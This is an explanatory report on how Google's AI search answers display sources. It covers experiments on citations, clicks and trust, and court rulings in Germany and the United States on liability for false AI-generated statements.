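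- **Public discussions:** Answers include previews of forum and social media posts, with context such as the creator's name or the community.
- **Subscription labels:** Google marks links to publications that the reader subscribes to.
- **Further reading:** Many answers end with links to articles on other aspects of the topic.

The first three changes can help a reader check an answer. A subscription label shows that the reader subscribes to a publication, which isn't evidence for the claim, and the further reading may cover topics that aren't in the answer.

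Google said people in early tests were significantly more likely to click links labeled as their subscriptions, but it gave no figures. It also gave no rollout details for most of the changes, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search*. Google had already tested inline links in 2024 and reported in *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews* that they sent more traffic to publishers.

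In September, the analytics company Peec AI reported that the share of AI Overviews with external links had risen from almost 0% to over 25%. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Showing More External Links*, repeated the figures but said they didn't "feel" right, and disclosed a small investment in the company. Taken literally, the starting figure conflicts with Xu and colleagues' audit, in which every AI Overview collected that spring had at least one link. Peec AI probably counted only links in the answer's text, not the source cards. If so, its data fits Google's announcement about inline links, but the published chart came without a description of the sample.

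In October, Google said it would place inline links "higher up in responses more frequently", according to Li (2026) in *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links*. It also began testing a section for links to official websites at the top of AI Mode answers, and said it would add context explaining why those links matter, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites*. In the rice example, such a section could put the health agency's page first. By then, the UK also required Google to attribute publishers' content more clearly, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK*.

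Later tests changed the source display in different ways. On October 29, Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing Dropping Citations Cards From AI Overviews*, relayed a report that Google was trying out AI Overviews without the source cards on computers. On November 11, Google was testing source icons at the bottom of the answer instead of the top, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Placing Citation/Source Icons At Bottom Of AI Overviews*. Six days later, Google was showing fully visible cards, which had previously been faded until the reader opened the Overview, as Schwartz (2026) noted in *Google AI Overviews With Unfaded Citation Cards*. Two people searching on the same day may therefore have seen quite different displays, and the findings of an experiment on one version may not apply to the next.

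### What the links leave out

A site's name often doesn't show what kind of page it is. A preview naming the geology software company would not have shown that the advice to eat rocks was a joke. A label reading "satire, republished from The Onion" would have helped, but a person or a program would first have had to recognize the satire. Google's new labels for forum posts are easier to produce because the platform already supplies the poster's name and the community. Perplexity shows indicators of source reliability, according to AI Design Patterns, but any such score has the weaknesses described earlier.

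Source displays also often leave out dates. Google's description of its hover previews mentions the site's name and the page's title, but not the date. A date would be especially useful when a newer page has replaced an older one, as with the rescheduled event described earlier. But dates can mislead, since some sites change the date on a page without changing much else.

Several links may also lead back to the same original source, as they did in a third of the answers from Tencent's search assistant. Grouping the links under a single marker doesn't tell the reader whether they are independent. The display could show "three reports, one original source" if the system has traced the copies.

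Readers can easily miss disagreement between sources because the model has usually written one version before the software adds links. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages conflicted on about 1.4% of claims. The average AI Overview contains about 13 claims, so there is roughly one such conflict in every five or six Overviews. Readers would learn of it only if the text mentioned it or they opened both pages.

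A sentence without a link is the hardest to interpret. The system may have found no support for it, or a link at the end of the paragraph may be meant to cover it. Google may also have left out a supporting link to keep the layout clear. Readers can't tell these possibilities apart on the screen, and only the first is a reason to doubt the sentence.

### Experiments on placement

He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, tested whether placement changes what people do. They asked 394 Americans to research a disputed question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and write a short essay. Everyone used an assistant built on the same Perplexity model. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see no sources or one of four displays:

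- **Collapsible list:** markers in the text, and a button that opens the full list
- **Hover cards:** markers that show a card with the source's details on hover
- **Footer:** cards below each answer
- **Sidebar:** cards beside the answer, lined up with the markers

People pointed at source cards an average of 26.7 times with the footer and 24.0 times with the sidebar, compared with 5.2 times with hover cards and 3.8 with the collapsible list. They rarely clicked on anything, averaging between 0.32 clicks per person with hover cards and 0.85 with the collapsible list.

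*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with 372 people and the same four displays. This time, participants first watched a video about their display and had to cite at least four sources in their essays.

| Display | Times pointing at a source card | Reading sessions | Total time reading sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover cards | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
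| Footer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

The collapsible list, which hid the most, led to the most reading. The researchers suggest that people who make the effort to open a source feel committed to reading it. A simpler explanation is that people with the collapsible list had fewer ways to find out what a source was without opening it, whereas hover cards often gave enough information. Reading times also varied widely between people. With the collapsible list, the standard deviation was 136 seconds, about twice the average, so a few keen readers probably account for much of the total.

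Pointing at a card with the cursor is weaker evidence of attention than reading it. Users will move the cursor across large, always-visible cards on the way to something else, which would inflate the figures for the footer and the sidebar.

The displays did fit differently into people's work. With hover cards, people often added a citation and went straight back to writing. With the sidebar, they stopped writing to look at sources after 52% of writing actions, compared with 32% for the collapsible list. Use of the footer's sources fell sharply after the fourth exchange, perhaps because the earlier lists had scrolled out of view. But about 60% of participants had stopped by then, so that result comes from a smaller group.

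### Does a sidebar improve thinking?

He and Liu also had a language model grade the essays in the second experiment for critical thinking. They concluded that the sidebar helped people cope with large numbers of sources. Their statistical model gives each display an effect that depends on the number of citations:

effect = a + b × n

Here a is the effect with no citations, b is the change for each additional citation, and n is the number of citations in the assistant's answers. The last column below applies the formula to 26 citations, about the average in the second experiment.

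| Effect of the sidebar on | a | b | Effect at 26 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported gain in knowledge (first experiment) | −1.93 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Change in agreement (first experiment) | 1.89 | −0.06 | 0.33 |
| Combining several sources (second experiment) | −1.53 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

The first two rows compare the sidebar with showing no sources, and the third compares the sidebar with the collapsible list. The numbers are on the scales of the statistical models, so they are not points on a test.

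He and Liu report that the sidebar reduced knowledge gains and increased agreement, but those results refer to *a*, the estimate for a conversation without citations. At a typical number of citations, the two parts of the formula nearly cancel out. The last column is a rough calculation from rounded coefficients, and the *b* for agreement was not statistically significant. Still, the calculation suggests that the sidebar would make little difference to the average reader, and that its advantage in combining sources appears mainly in conversations with well over 22 citations.

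Even that advantage may not come from the sidebar alone. The researchers assigned the displays at random but not the number of citations, which depended partly on what people asked. Someone who asks more probing questions may get more citations and also write a better essay. The sidebar could help these people in particular, so adding citations would not necessarily help everyone who has a sidebar.

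Neither experiment measured whether people caught mistakes, and the second found no significant effect of the display on trust. The participants were writing essays, which gave them much more reason to look at sources than someone who wants to know how long rice keeps.

### Quotations, highlighting and labels

The cards in both experiments contained the same title, site name and extract, so the results concern only where a source appears. They can't show whether a quotation beside each claim would help readers spot errors. To test that, researchers would need to include answers whose quotations don't support the claims and count how many readers notice.

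Some evidence supports highlighting uncertain passages. Aral and colleagues cite experiments in which search tools based on language models halved the time people needed for a task. People were about as accurate as with ordinary search when the model was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. Aral and colleagues say that signals such as confidence highlighting and contested-claim badges reduce this overreliance without slowing people down. But in the same paper, they list both features among those that researchers should test in randomized experiments. The case for badges in particular therefore looks less settled than their recommendation implies.

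The usefulness of highlighting depends on how accurately the system estimates confidence. If 11 of 100 claims lack support, as in Xu and colleagues' audit, a highlighter might mark nine of them and mistakenly mark nine of the 89 supported claims too. Half of the marked claims would then be supported, so readers might start to ignore the marks. The two unmarked claims that lack support would look more reliable than they would without highlighting.

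Google's result about subscriptions shows that a label on a source can change what people click, but not whether it helps them judge a claim. Ouyang and Narechania list credibility warnings among the designs that still need study.

### Claim-level citations and contested-claim badges

Aral and colleagues want every nontrivial claim in an AI answer to link to a specific passage that readers could open with one click. They hope this would encourage people to read more sources and send more traffic to publishers. Readers who knew that every other claim had a link would also notice that the sentence about freezing rice had none.

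To link each claim to its evidence, a system would have to split the answer into claims, find a passage for each, check that the passage supports the claim, and delete or mark any claim that fails. The last step matters most, because a system that links the nearest passage even when the check fails sends the reader to evidence that doesn't support the claim. A comparison such as "British advice on rice is stricter than American advice" would need two passages, one for each country.

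All this takes up space. A typical AI Overview has about 13 claims and eight links, so linking every claim would often require more links. Ouyang and Narechania say that inline links are easy to find but can clutter the text. Moving the details into a hover card solves the problem on a computer but not on a phone.

If a reader needs 20 seconds to open and read each passage, checking 13 claims would take more than four minutes and use up most of the time saved by reading a summary. So claim-level links are most useful for checking the one or two claims that matter, such as a dose or a deadline.

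A contested-claim badge would mark a statement on which reputable sources disagree. Naphade's tests showed that models can detect many conflicts when asked, but not every conflict deserves a badge. Of the kinds of conflict that Cattan and colleagues identified, a badge would suit differing opinions and research findings, but not a page that is out of date. Badging misinformation would do harm by presenting a false claim as one side of a debate. Counting only reputable sources is supposed to prevent this, but deciding which sources are reputable requires a reliability score or a person's judgment. A badge would not have helped with the hot-dog ranking, because no other page contradicted it.

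For subjects such as public health and emergencies, Aral and colleagues also propose that regulators set a "link-out floor", a minimum number of diverse sources that must be visible without scrolling. If "diverse" meant only different websites, copies of one press release on several sites would meet the requirement. The rule would have to count sources whose information originated independently, which is much harder for a company to establish and for a regulator to check than the number of websites.

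Showing sources more visibly can make readers trust an answer more than they should, because they may assume that someone has checked any answer with links. Citations for individual claims could make this worse, since a highlighted passage looks like proof even when it comes from a poor source or leaves out a warning in the next paragraph.

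## How often readers check sources, and what citations do to trust

People click fewer ordinary search results when Google shows an AI Overview, and they rarely click the links inside it, but these click rates don't measure how often they check a claim. Someone who reads that cooked rice keeps for a day might click an ordinary result to find a recipe, or a link in the answer because its title looks interesting. Checking the claim means finding the relevant passage in a source and comparing it with the answer. People can sometimes do this without clicking, because a preview or the extract under an ordinary result is enough.

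Clicks are much easier to record than checking, so most of the evidence is about clicks.

### Pew's browsing data

The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears*, published in July 2025. Pew used the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. The participants made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, 18% of which produced an AI summary.

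People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

Pew had the web addresses people visited, but not the results pages they saw. So it ran every search again in April and counted a click when the next address a person visited matched a link on the new page. It collected only the first three links in each summary. If someone clicked a fourth link, or a result that had since dropped off the page, Pew usually counted them as leaving for another site, so the true click rates were probably higher.

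The difference between the 8% and 15% click rates is a correlation that could exist even if summaries had no effect, because Google doesn't show summaries at random. In Pew's data, they appeared for 53% of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of those with one or two. Someone who types the name of a bank usually wants to visit its website and will click, while someone who asks what year a ship sank may find the date in an ordinary search extract and stop there. Google told MediaPost that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed query-set".

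### A randomized experiment

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by deciding at random who saw AI Overviews. In January 2026, they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a computer and had them install an extension for two weeks. For 396 people, Google worked as usual. For another 374, the extension removed each AI Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure whether there had been one.

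The extension also recorded when Google tried to show an Overview, which happened for about 42% of searches, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of search with and without one.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an Overview** | | |
| Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| **Searches that didn't trigger one** | | |
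| Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

These counts leave out ads. When an AI Overview appeared, it reduced clicks to outside sites by 38% and increased zero-click searches, those without any such click, by 33%. In a later version of the paper, Agarwal and Sen put the effects at 39.8% and 34.5%. The drop in clicks already accounts for the clicks that Overviews generate, because the researchers counted clicks from anywhere on the results page. When a search didn't trigger an Overview, the extension had nothing to remove, and the two groups behaved almost the same.

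The results also suggest that Pew's comparison wasn't very misleading. With Overviews hidden, searches that would have triggered one averaged 0.61 clicks, compared with 0.66 for other searches, so the type of search explains little of the difference in clicks, at least for these participants. In Pew's data, people clicked a link 40% less often when there was a summary (in about 9% of visits, compared with 15% without one). The close match with the experiment is partly luck, since the two studies observed different people almost a year apart.

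Their overall click rates differ widely. Without an Overview, about half of the searches in the experiment led to a click, compared with 15% in Pew's study. Pew's matching method probably explains part of the gap, and the experiment accepted only people who browsed a lot on a computer. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports an estimate between the two, from the company SparkToro, that up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to an outside site. The effect of AI Overviews on clicks is better established than the overall share of searches that end without a click.

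Removing Overviews from the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared, raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. Removing them from lower down made no difference, but Google chose the positions, so the searches may also have differed. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*, the lost clicks came mainly from searches for information. When the researchers swapped the groups after two weeks, the pattern reversed.

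Links inside the Overviews received about 8% of all clicks in the experiment. Pew's 1% figure is a share of visits. As a share of clicks on pages with a summary, it would be about 11%, so the two studies roughly agree.

The extension sent a third group of 295 people to AI Mode for every search. Many of them removed the extension or found ways around it. Those who stayed clicked through to websites even less than people using ordinary Google, but they may not be typical.

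### Were the lost clicks worth less?

Google argues that the number of clicks is the wrong measure. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that total clicks from Google's unpaid results to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year. She added that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", after which the person doesn't quickly return to the results. The post gave no figures. In April 2026, she said that AI Overviews mostly remove "bounce clicks", where someone opens a page, sees a fact and leaves (Search Engine Land, *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*). By her account, people who want to read an article for five minutes will still do so.

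The revised version of the experiment tested the claim that Overviews mostly remove hasty visits. If that were true, the extra clicks that people made without Overviews should have been worse than the rest. Search Engine Journal reports that about four in ten clicks led back to the results page in both groups, and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds. Time spent on the sites didn't differ significantly either.

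A large difference in quality between the extra clicks and the others would probably have been visible, but a small one could have gone undetected. The extra clicks made up 0.23 of the 0.61 clicks per search in the group without Overviews. If 60% of the extra clicks and 40% of the others had led straight back to Google, the average for that group would have been about 48%.

Google's claim about total clicks could still be true. Reid compared one year with the next, and the total can stay level if people search more often. Agarwal and Sen found no change in the number of searches, but their two-week study was too short to show whether AI answers gradually change people's habits.

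This debate also overlooks that readers can use bounce clicks to check claims. Someone who opens the food safety agency's page, finds the one-day limit for rice and goes straight back has checked the claim efficiently, even though that isn't a quality click by Google's definition. Time on a page may be a reasonable guide to how much a visit earns the publisher, but it is a poor guide to whether readers are checking answers.

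### Hovering and clicking in chat assistants

Ouyang and Narechania, who compared how nine assistants display their sources, also watched 12 undergraduates use the assistants. They had the students ask each assistant a set of questions, study the answers and judge their accuracy. The questions included why leaves change color in the fall and whether renewable energy or carbon capture does more against climate change. The researchers gave the students no instructions about sources.

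The students hovered over sources and clicked on them most often with ChatGPT, at rates of about 22% and 12% respectively. They often agreed with an answer without looking at any source.

With only 12 students, the differences between assistants mean little. The low rates of checking are more informative because the students had been told to judge accuracy. Most people asking a question haven't been, so they probably check even less. But the students may have already known some of the answers and had no reason to look.

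Other experiments also found few clicks. In He and Liu's first experiment, described earlier, people writing essays clicked on sources less than once on average.

### Random citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations increase trust even when they have nothing to do with the answer. In March 2024, each of 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 generated the answers, which were at most three sentences long.

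The researchers randomly assigned people to see answers with zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number that showed a web address when the reader hovered over it. Some people saw addresses from a Google search for the answer's text. Others saw addresses from earlier participants' questions, so the cited pages could be unrelated to the answer.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. After adjusting for people's backgrounds, the researchers estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, but still about 0.13 points higher than with no citations.

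A gain of 0.13 points is weak evidence for Ding and colleagues' conclusion that even random citations raise trust. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way, and the true margin is probably wider because each person gave ten ratings, which are not independent. The study gives stronger evidence that relevance mattered little, since replacing every citation with an unrelated one lowered trust by only about a quarter of a point.

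Most people never saw that the citations were random. They pointed at a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8%. Even then they saw only a web address, which can reveal an unrelated page but can't confirm a claim. When people checked an answer with random citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citations. The extra trust from random citations may disappear once people check them, though this comparison includes few answers.

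People who checked an answer also tended to trust it less. Ding and colleagues interpret this using the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means you stop monitoring them. On this view, doubt leads people to check. But what people saw when they checked could also have lowered their trust. The researchers didn't assign checking at random, so they can't separate the two explanations.

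### One bad link among several

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment in March and April 2024, using text from real Google AI answers. They showed each of 4,927 American adults nine answers. Five were about policy disputes such as gun control, and the others were about inflation, jobs replaced by AI, adult vaccines and climate change. Participants rated whether each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, and the researchers combined these ratings into a trust score.

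The wording of the answers was the same for everyone, so differences in trust came from the presentation. One group of 814 people saw the answers without links, and another group of 785 saw them with clickable links. The links increased trust and willingness to share the answer with a friend. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree and those who didn't work in technology. When the researchers analyzed the nine topics separately, they found a clear increase in trust for only three: inflation, jobs replaced by AI and civilian oversight of the police.

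For the group that saw links, the researchers also randomly varied whether the links were good. The bad links made no detectable difference to trust. Li and Aral call this a "veneer of rigor", in which references increase trust even when they are broken or invented.

The test was narrower than that description suggests. In seven of the nine answers, the researchers replaced only one link with a broken, irrelevant or invented one. They left the other two answers alone because Google's own references for them were already faulty. The experiment therefore shows that one bad link tends not to reduce trust, but not that people trust an answer with only bad links as much as one with good links. Ding and colleagues came closer to testing that with random citations, which lowered trust somewhat.

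Links also had the benefit of leading people to click more and spend more time on each answer. But among everyone who saw AI answers, people who trusted the answers more clicked more and spent less time on them. The clicking result seems to conflict with Ding and colleagues' finding that people who checked sources trusted answers less. The two behaviors may differ, because people can click a link out of interest in the subject, while someone who only reveals a web address is probably wondering about the source. Both results are correlations, so neither shows how checking affects trust.

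Li and Aral also tested highlighting, one of the remedies discussed in the previous section. They marked well-supported statements in green and doubtful ones in orange. This lowered trust in the answers, even when an answer contained both colors. Lower trust is an improvement only if it falls mainly on wrong claims, and the experiment didn't test that. Neither experiment measured whether people could tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so they show what raises trust but not whether that trust was justified.

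### What survey answers add

At the end of their experiment, Agarwal and Sen asked people how satisfied they were with their searches. People who had seen AI Overviews and people who hadn't gave similar ratings for result quality and ease of finding information. Agarwal warned in an interview with Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that people might not remember a small convenience two weeks later. But the survey could detect large differences, since people in the AI Mode group gave much lower ratings.

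Users' satisfaction with an answer doesn't show whether it was right. Someone who reads a wrong storage limit for rice and never finds out will be as satisfied as someone who reads the right one. In Ouyang and Narechania's test, satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, even for assistants whose sources the researchers had rated poorly.

Stated trust is also a poor guide to behavior. Before the experiment, Agarwal and Sen's participants rated their trust in AI-generated information at only about 3.4 out of 5, but they still clicked far less when an Overview appeared.

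A survey about checking could also give very different results depending on the question. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 42% of the people who saw citations pointed at one at least once, but people looked in fewer than 10% of cases. If asked whether they had ever looked at the sources, 42% could truthfully have said yes.

### When not checking is reasonable

Checking takes time, and most claims in AI answers are supported. A simple rule is that a check is worth making when

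p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the claim is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is the loss from believing it, and c is the time the check takes. Suppose checking takes 30 seconds and reveals 80% of errors, and 3% of claims are wrong. (Xu and colleagues found that cited pages contradicted 2.7% of claims in AI Overviews, although a contradicted claim isn't always false.) The check is worthwhile if believing a wrong claim would lose the reader more than 30/(0.03 × 0.8) = 1,250 seconds, or about 21 minutes. If 10% of claims are wrong, the threshold falls to about six minutes.

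By this rule, few people need to check the release date of a film. Missing a tax deadline or getting food poisoning is far worse than losing 21 minutes, so answers about tax deadlines and food safety are worth checking. A low overall rate of checking would be reasonable if people checked the answers that matter. The click studies don't show whether people do, because the researchers didn't record what was at stake in each search.

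The rule is hard to apply because readers don't know the error rate for the answer in front of them. Unsupported claims cluster in certain answers, and a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. People who never check get little feedback, so they may keep assuming that errors are rare. Links can make this worse by increasing trust without improving accuracy.

Many people seem to judge first whether an answer is plausible and look further only if it surprises them. This works well for advice to eat rocks or put glue on pizza, but badly for the normal range of a liver test, because most patients have no idea what number to expect.

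Opening the cited page can expose a claim that the page contradicts, but not an error that the answer repeats from the page. A reader who followed Google's link about eating rocks would have found the same advice there. For a decision about health or money, comparing the answer with a source the reader already has reason to trust is safer, but it takes longer than 30 seconds.

Checking a claim, or skipping the check, can be reasonable for one reader but wasteful or harmful when millions see the same answer. A million people who each spend 30 seconds checking one claim use more than 8,000 hours, and if none of them checks, an error reaches them all. The company that wrote the answer could check the claim once for everyone in a tiny fraction of that time. This is a strong practical reason not to leave checking to readers, whatever the courts decide about readers' duty to check.

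## Who is liable for a false answer

In 2026, courts in Munich and Aachen ordered Google to stop showing false accusations in its AI answers. In a trademark dispute, a Berlin court described the same kind of answer as just a new format for search results. The courts had to decide whether an AI search answer is the provider's own statement or a pointer to other people's statements.

A newspaper that prints a false accusation is normally responsible for it. A search engine that links to the newspaper's page usually isn't, or has to act only after a complaint. AI search resembles both, because it writes new sentences, as a newspaper does, but draws on other people's pages and links to them, as a search engine does.

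### The Munich injunction

In January 2026, when people typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop into Google, Google suggested the search term "Betrugsmasche" (scam). If they accepted the suggestion, an AI Overview described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It linked the shop to two unrelated companies and to "subscription traps", in which customers unknowingly sign up for paid subscriptions. It also advised readers not to pay unjustified demands and to be extremely careful.

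The publisher and a subsidiary sued, and on May 28 Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted most of the injunction they wanted (case 26 O 869/26). One of the main sources linked in the Overviews was a law firm's warning about a different company. The warning didn't mention the publishers, and none of the other linked pages connected them with that company.

The publishers had complained by email on February 2. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they then used. A search on February 10 still produced a similar text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information.

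German law lets people demand an end to an unlawful attack on their reputation without proving fault. It distinguishes between those who cause the harm directly and those who only contribute to it. In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice put search engines in the second group, so they must act on a search result only after learning of an obvious violation. Google argued that this rule also covered AI Overviews.

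The Munich court disagreed and held Google directly responsible. The Overview answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings and added advice. Google chose to offer the AI and controlled its algorithms. Most importantly, some of the Overview's claims appeared on none of the linked pages, so they could not be other people's statements.

The court also found that the reasons for treating search engines leniently don't apply to AI Overviews. A search engine can't investigate every page it links to, but Google can compare an Overview with the pages behind it. People need search engines to navigate the web, but they can manage without AI Overviews. And if Google were not responsible, the publishers might have had no one to sue, because the linked websites had never made the accusation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds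 in Munich* (2026) lists this gap in protection as one of the decision's three main grounds, along with Google's own wording and the claims found in no source.

Google argued that readers could use the links to check the answer and knew they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse the person who made it. German courts already apply this principle to front-page headlines that people read without turning to the article. The Overview made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to look further. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if readers had to check every link. The low rates of checking described in the previous section support the court's view of how people read these answers.

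The court didn't have to decide whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained. It ruled that the duty isn't limited to obvious violations.

Some of the accusations were opinions, which German law protects more strongly than factual claims. The court gave little weight to Google's interest in expressing them because an algorithm produced them, they reflected no one's convictions, and they relied on a false connection.

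By the time of the hearing, Google was showing a different text, with a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. The case continued because Google had not given a binding promise to stop showing the old claims and couldn't rule out that they would return.

The publishers didn't win on every point. They failed to show that a claim about working with a debt collector was false. The court also refused to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions dishonestly and collected debts, because it found that neither Overview contained it. This is a little surprising, since the first Overview, as reproduced in the published judgment, ends with a warning about "a known scheme" that does exactly this.

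The order carries fines of up to €250,000 per violation but awards no damages. It is a preliminary injunction, so the publishers could support their case with a sworn statement instead of full proof. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), and the ruling was not yet final in June. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) discussed the ruling in mid-October without mentioning any decision on appeal.

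### Other German decisions

The first two court orders date from September 2025. In the Frankfurt case, a doctors' association argued under competition law that Google was abusing its market power by giving patients false information in an AI Overview about penis-lengthening surgery. The regional court accepted that a false AI Overview could in principle break competition law, but rejected the claim because it didn't consider this one false when read as a whole.

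In Hamburg, the campaign group Campact obtained an injunction against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. Grok had posted on the social network X that taxpayers' money funded Campact, but the group relies on donations. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement because it appeared on Grok's account. The case was easier than the one in Munich because a post from a company's own account looks much less like a search result.

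Berlin Regional Court II (2026) took a different view on June 1, four days after the Munich ruling. A perfume company had sued because AI Overviews and AI Mode named its brands when listing cheap imitations. Under EU trademark law, the company had to show that Google was using the brands in its own commercial communication. The court found that the links and previews would lead a reasonably attentive user to see the answer as a summary of search results, and that Google didn't need to distance itself from the content.

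The court also stated that Google has no influence on which sources the answer uses. This is hard to accept because Google's ranking systems select them, even if nobody at Google picks the pages by hand. The court's narrower point, that nothing suggested Google was favoring its advertisers, is more convincing.

Both rulings can be right. The law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) notes that the Berlin answers largely stayed within what the search results contained, while the Munich answers went beyond them. The legal tests also differed, because a company can be responsible for a false statement without using a trademark to advertise. But the courts seem to disagree about the effect of links. The Berlin court found that links showed readers the content came from others, while the Munich court found that they made no difference.

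The most recent of these decisions follows the Munich decision. In August 2026, a doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital until June learned that AI Mode connected his name with a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits. All of these concerned another former professor. He wrote to Google the same day, but Google said it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September didn't help either. On September 24, the Aachen Regional Court banned the statements (case 8 O 268/26).

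According to Pfitzer, the court held that Google could easily have learned that the claims were false by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. That may have been true here, but it is poor general advice, since a model can also accept a false objection. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, is a better check.

### Section 230 in the United States

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If someone posts a lie about a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the person who posted it but generally not Facebook, even if Facebook knows about the post and leaves it up. The protection doesn't cover content the service creates itself, because the statute defines a provider as anyone responsible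 "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

In 2016, a federal appeals court applied Section 230 to a Google search extract. The extract came from a web page that listed court cases, and it joined the end of one entry to the start of the next, so Colin O'Kroley's name appeared right after the words "indecency with a child". His own case had nothing to do with that. The court dismissed his lawsuit because the words came from someone else's page and Google had only shortened the text automatically.

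A provider could argue that an AI answer is a longer and smoother extract of this kind, although a language model writes new sentences, whereas every word of O'Kroley's extract was on the page. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content goes beyond selecting or digesting what others have written and so isn't protected. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the politicians who wrote Section 230, have also said it shouldn't cover generative AI. None of these remarks binds a court, and no appeals court had settled the question by the end of 2025.

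The defense should be strongest when an answer closely follows its sources and weakest when it adds a claim they don't contain. If that claim appears on no other page, the victim has no other provider to sue.

### Fault, and three American lawsuits

A company can still win a defamation case without Section 230. The plaintiff must show that the company was at fault for communicating a false statement of fact about them to someone else. Public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the likelihood that it was. The Supreme Court introduced this rule for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later extended it to public figures. Private people generally need to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

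These tests fit software badly, because no person at the company knows about a sentence when the model writes it. Plaintiffs therefore have to rely on how the company designed the product, or on what it did after someone complained.

*Walters v. OpenAI* shows how hard it can be to hold an AI company liable for a false answer. In 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun rights foundation. The summary included a made-up accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl soon found that the accusation was false and never published it.

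In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI on several separate grounds. The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what Riehl already knew. The judge also found that Walters had proved neither negligence nor actual malice and had suffered no harm, and that releasing a product that sometimes makes mistakes is not negligent in itself. Because Walters's claim failed on so many grounds, the case is a weak guide to what would happen if customers believed a false answer and acted on it.

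Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in March 2025 over a statement in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. The company says customers canceled contracts as a result, and it wants more than $100 million. If the court treats it as a private business, it would probably have to prove only negligence. By the end of 2025, the two sides had argued over whether the case belonged in state or federal court, but no court had ruled on liability.

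The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 for at least $15 million. He says Google's models falsely linked him to sexual assault and other crimes and cited invented news articles as evidence. He earlier sued Meta over similar claims, and Meta settled. Google asked the court to dismiss the case in November 2025, arguing that Starbuck had misused developer tools to produce the statements and had not named anyone who was misled by them.

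Starbuck is well known enough that he may have to prove actual malice. His best argument is that he complained repeatedly, so Google knew about the problem while it continued. Complaints would then matter in American law too, as evidence of what the company knew, whereas in Munich a complaint helped establish a duty to check.

### Could a health answer be a defective product?

If an AI Overview leaves out a warning and a patient misreads a liver test as a result, defamation law can't help the patient, because the answer accuses no one. The EU's new Product Liability Directive might help, because it makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products without requiring proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

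The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, and free products can also qualify. It covers physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. It doesn't cover damage to reputation or a business's lost income, so it would not have helped the Munich publishers.

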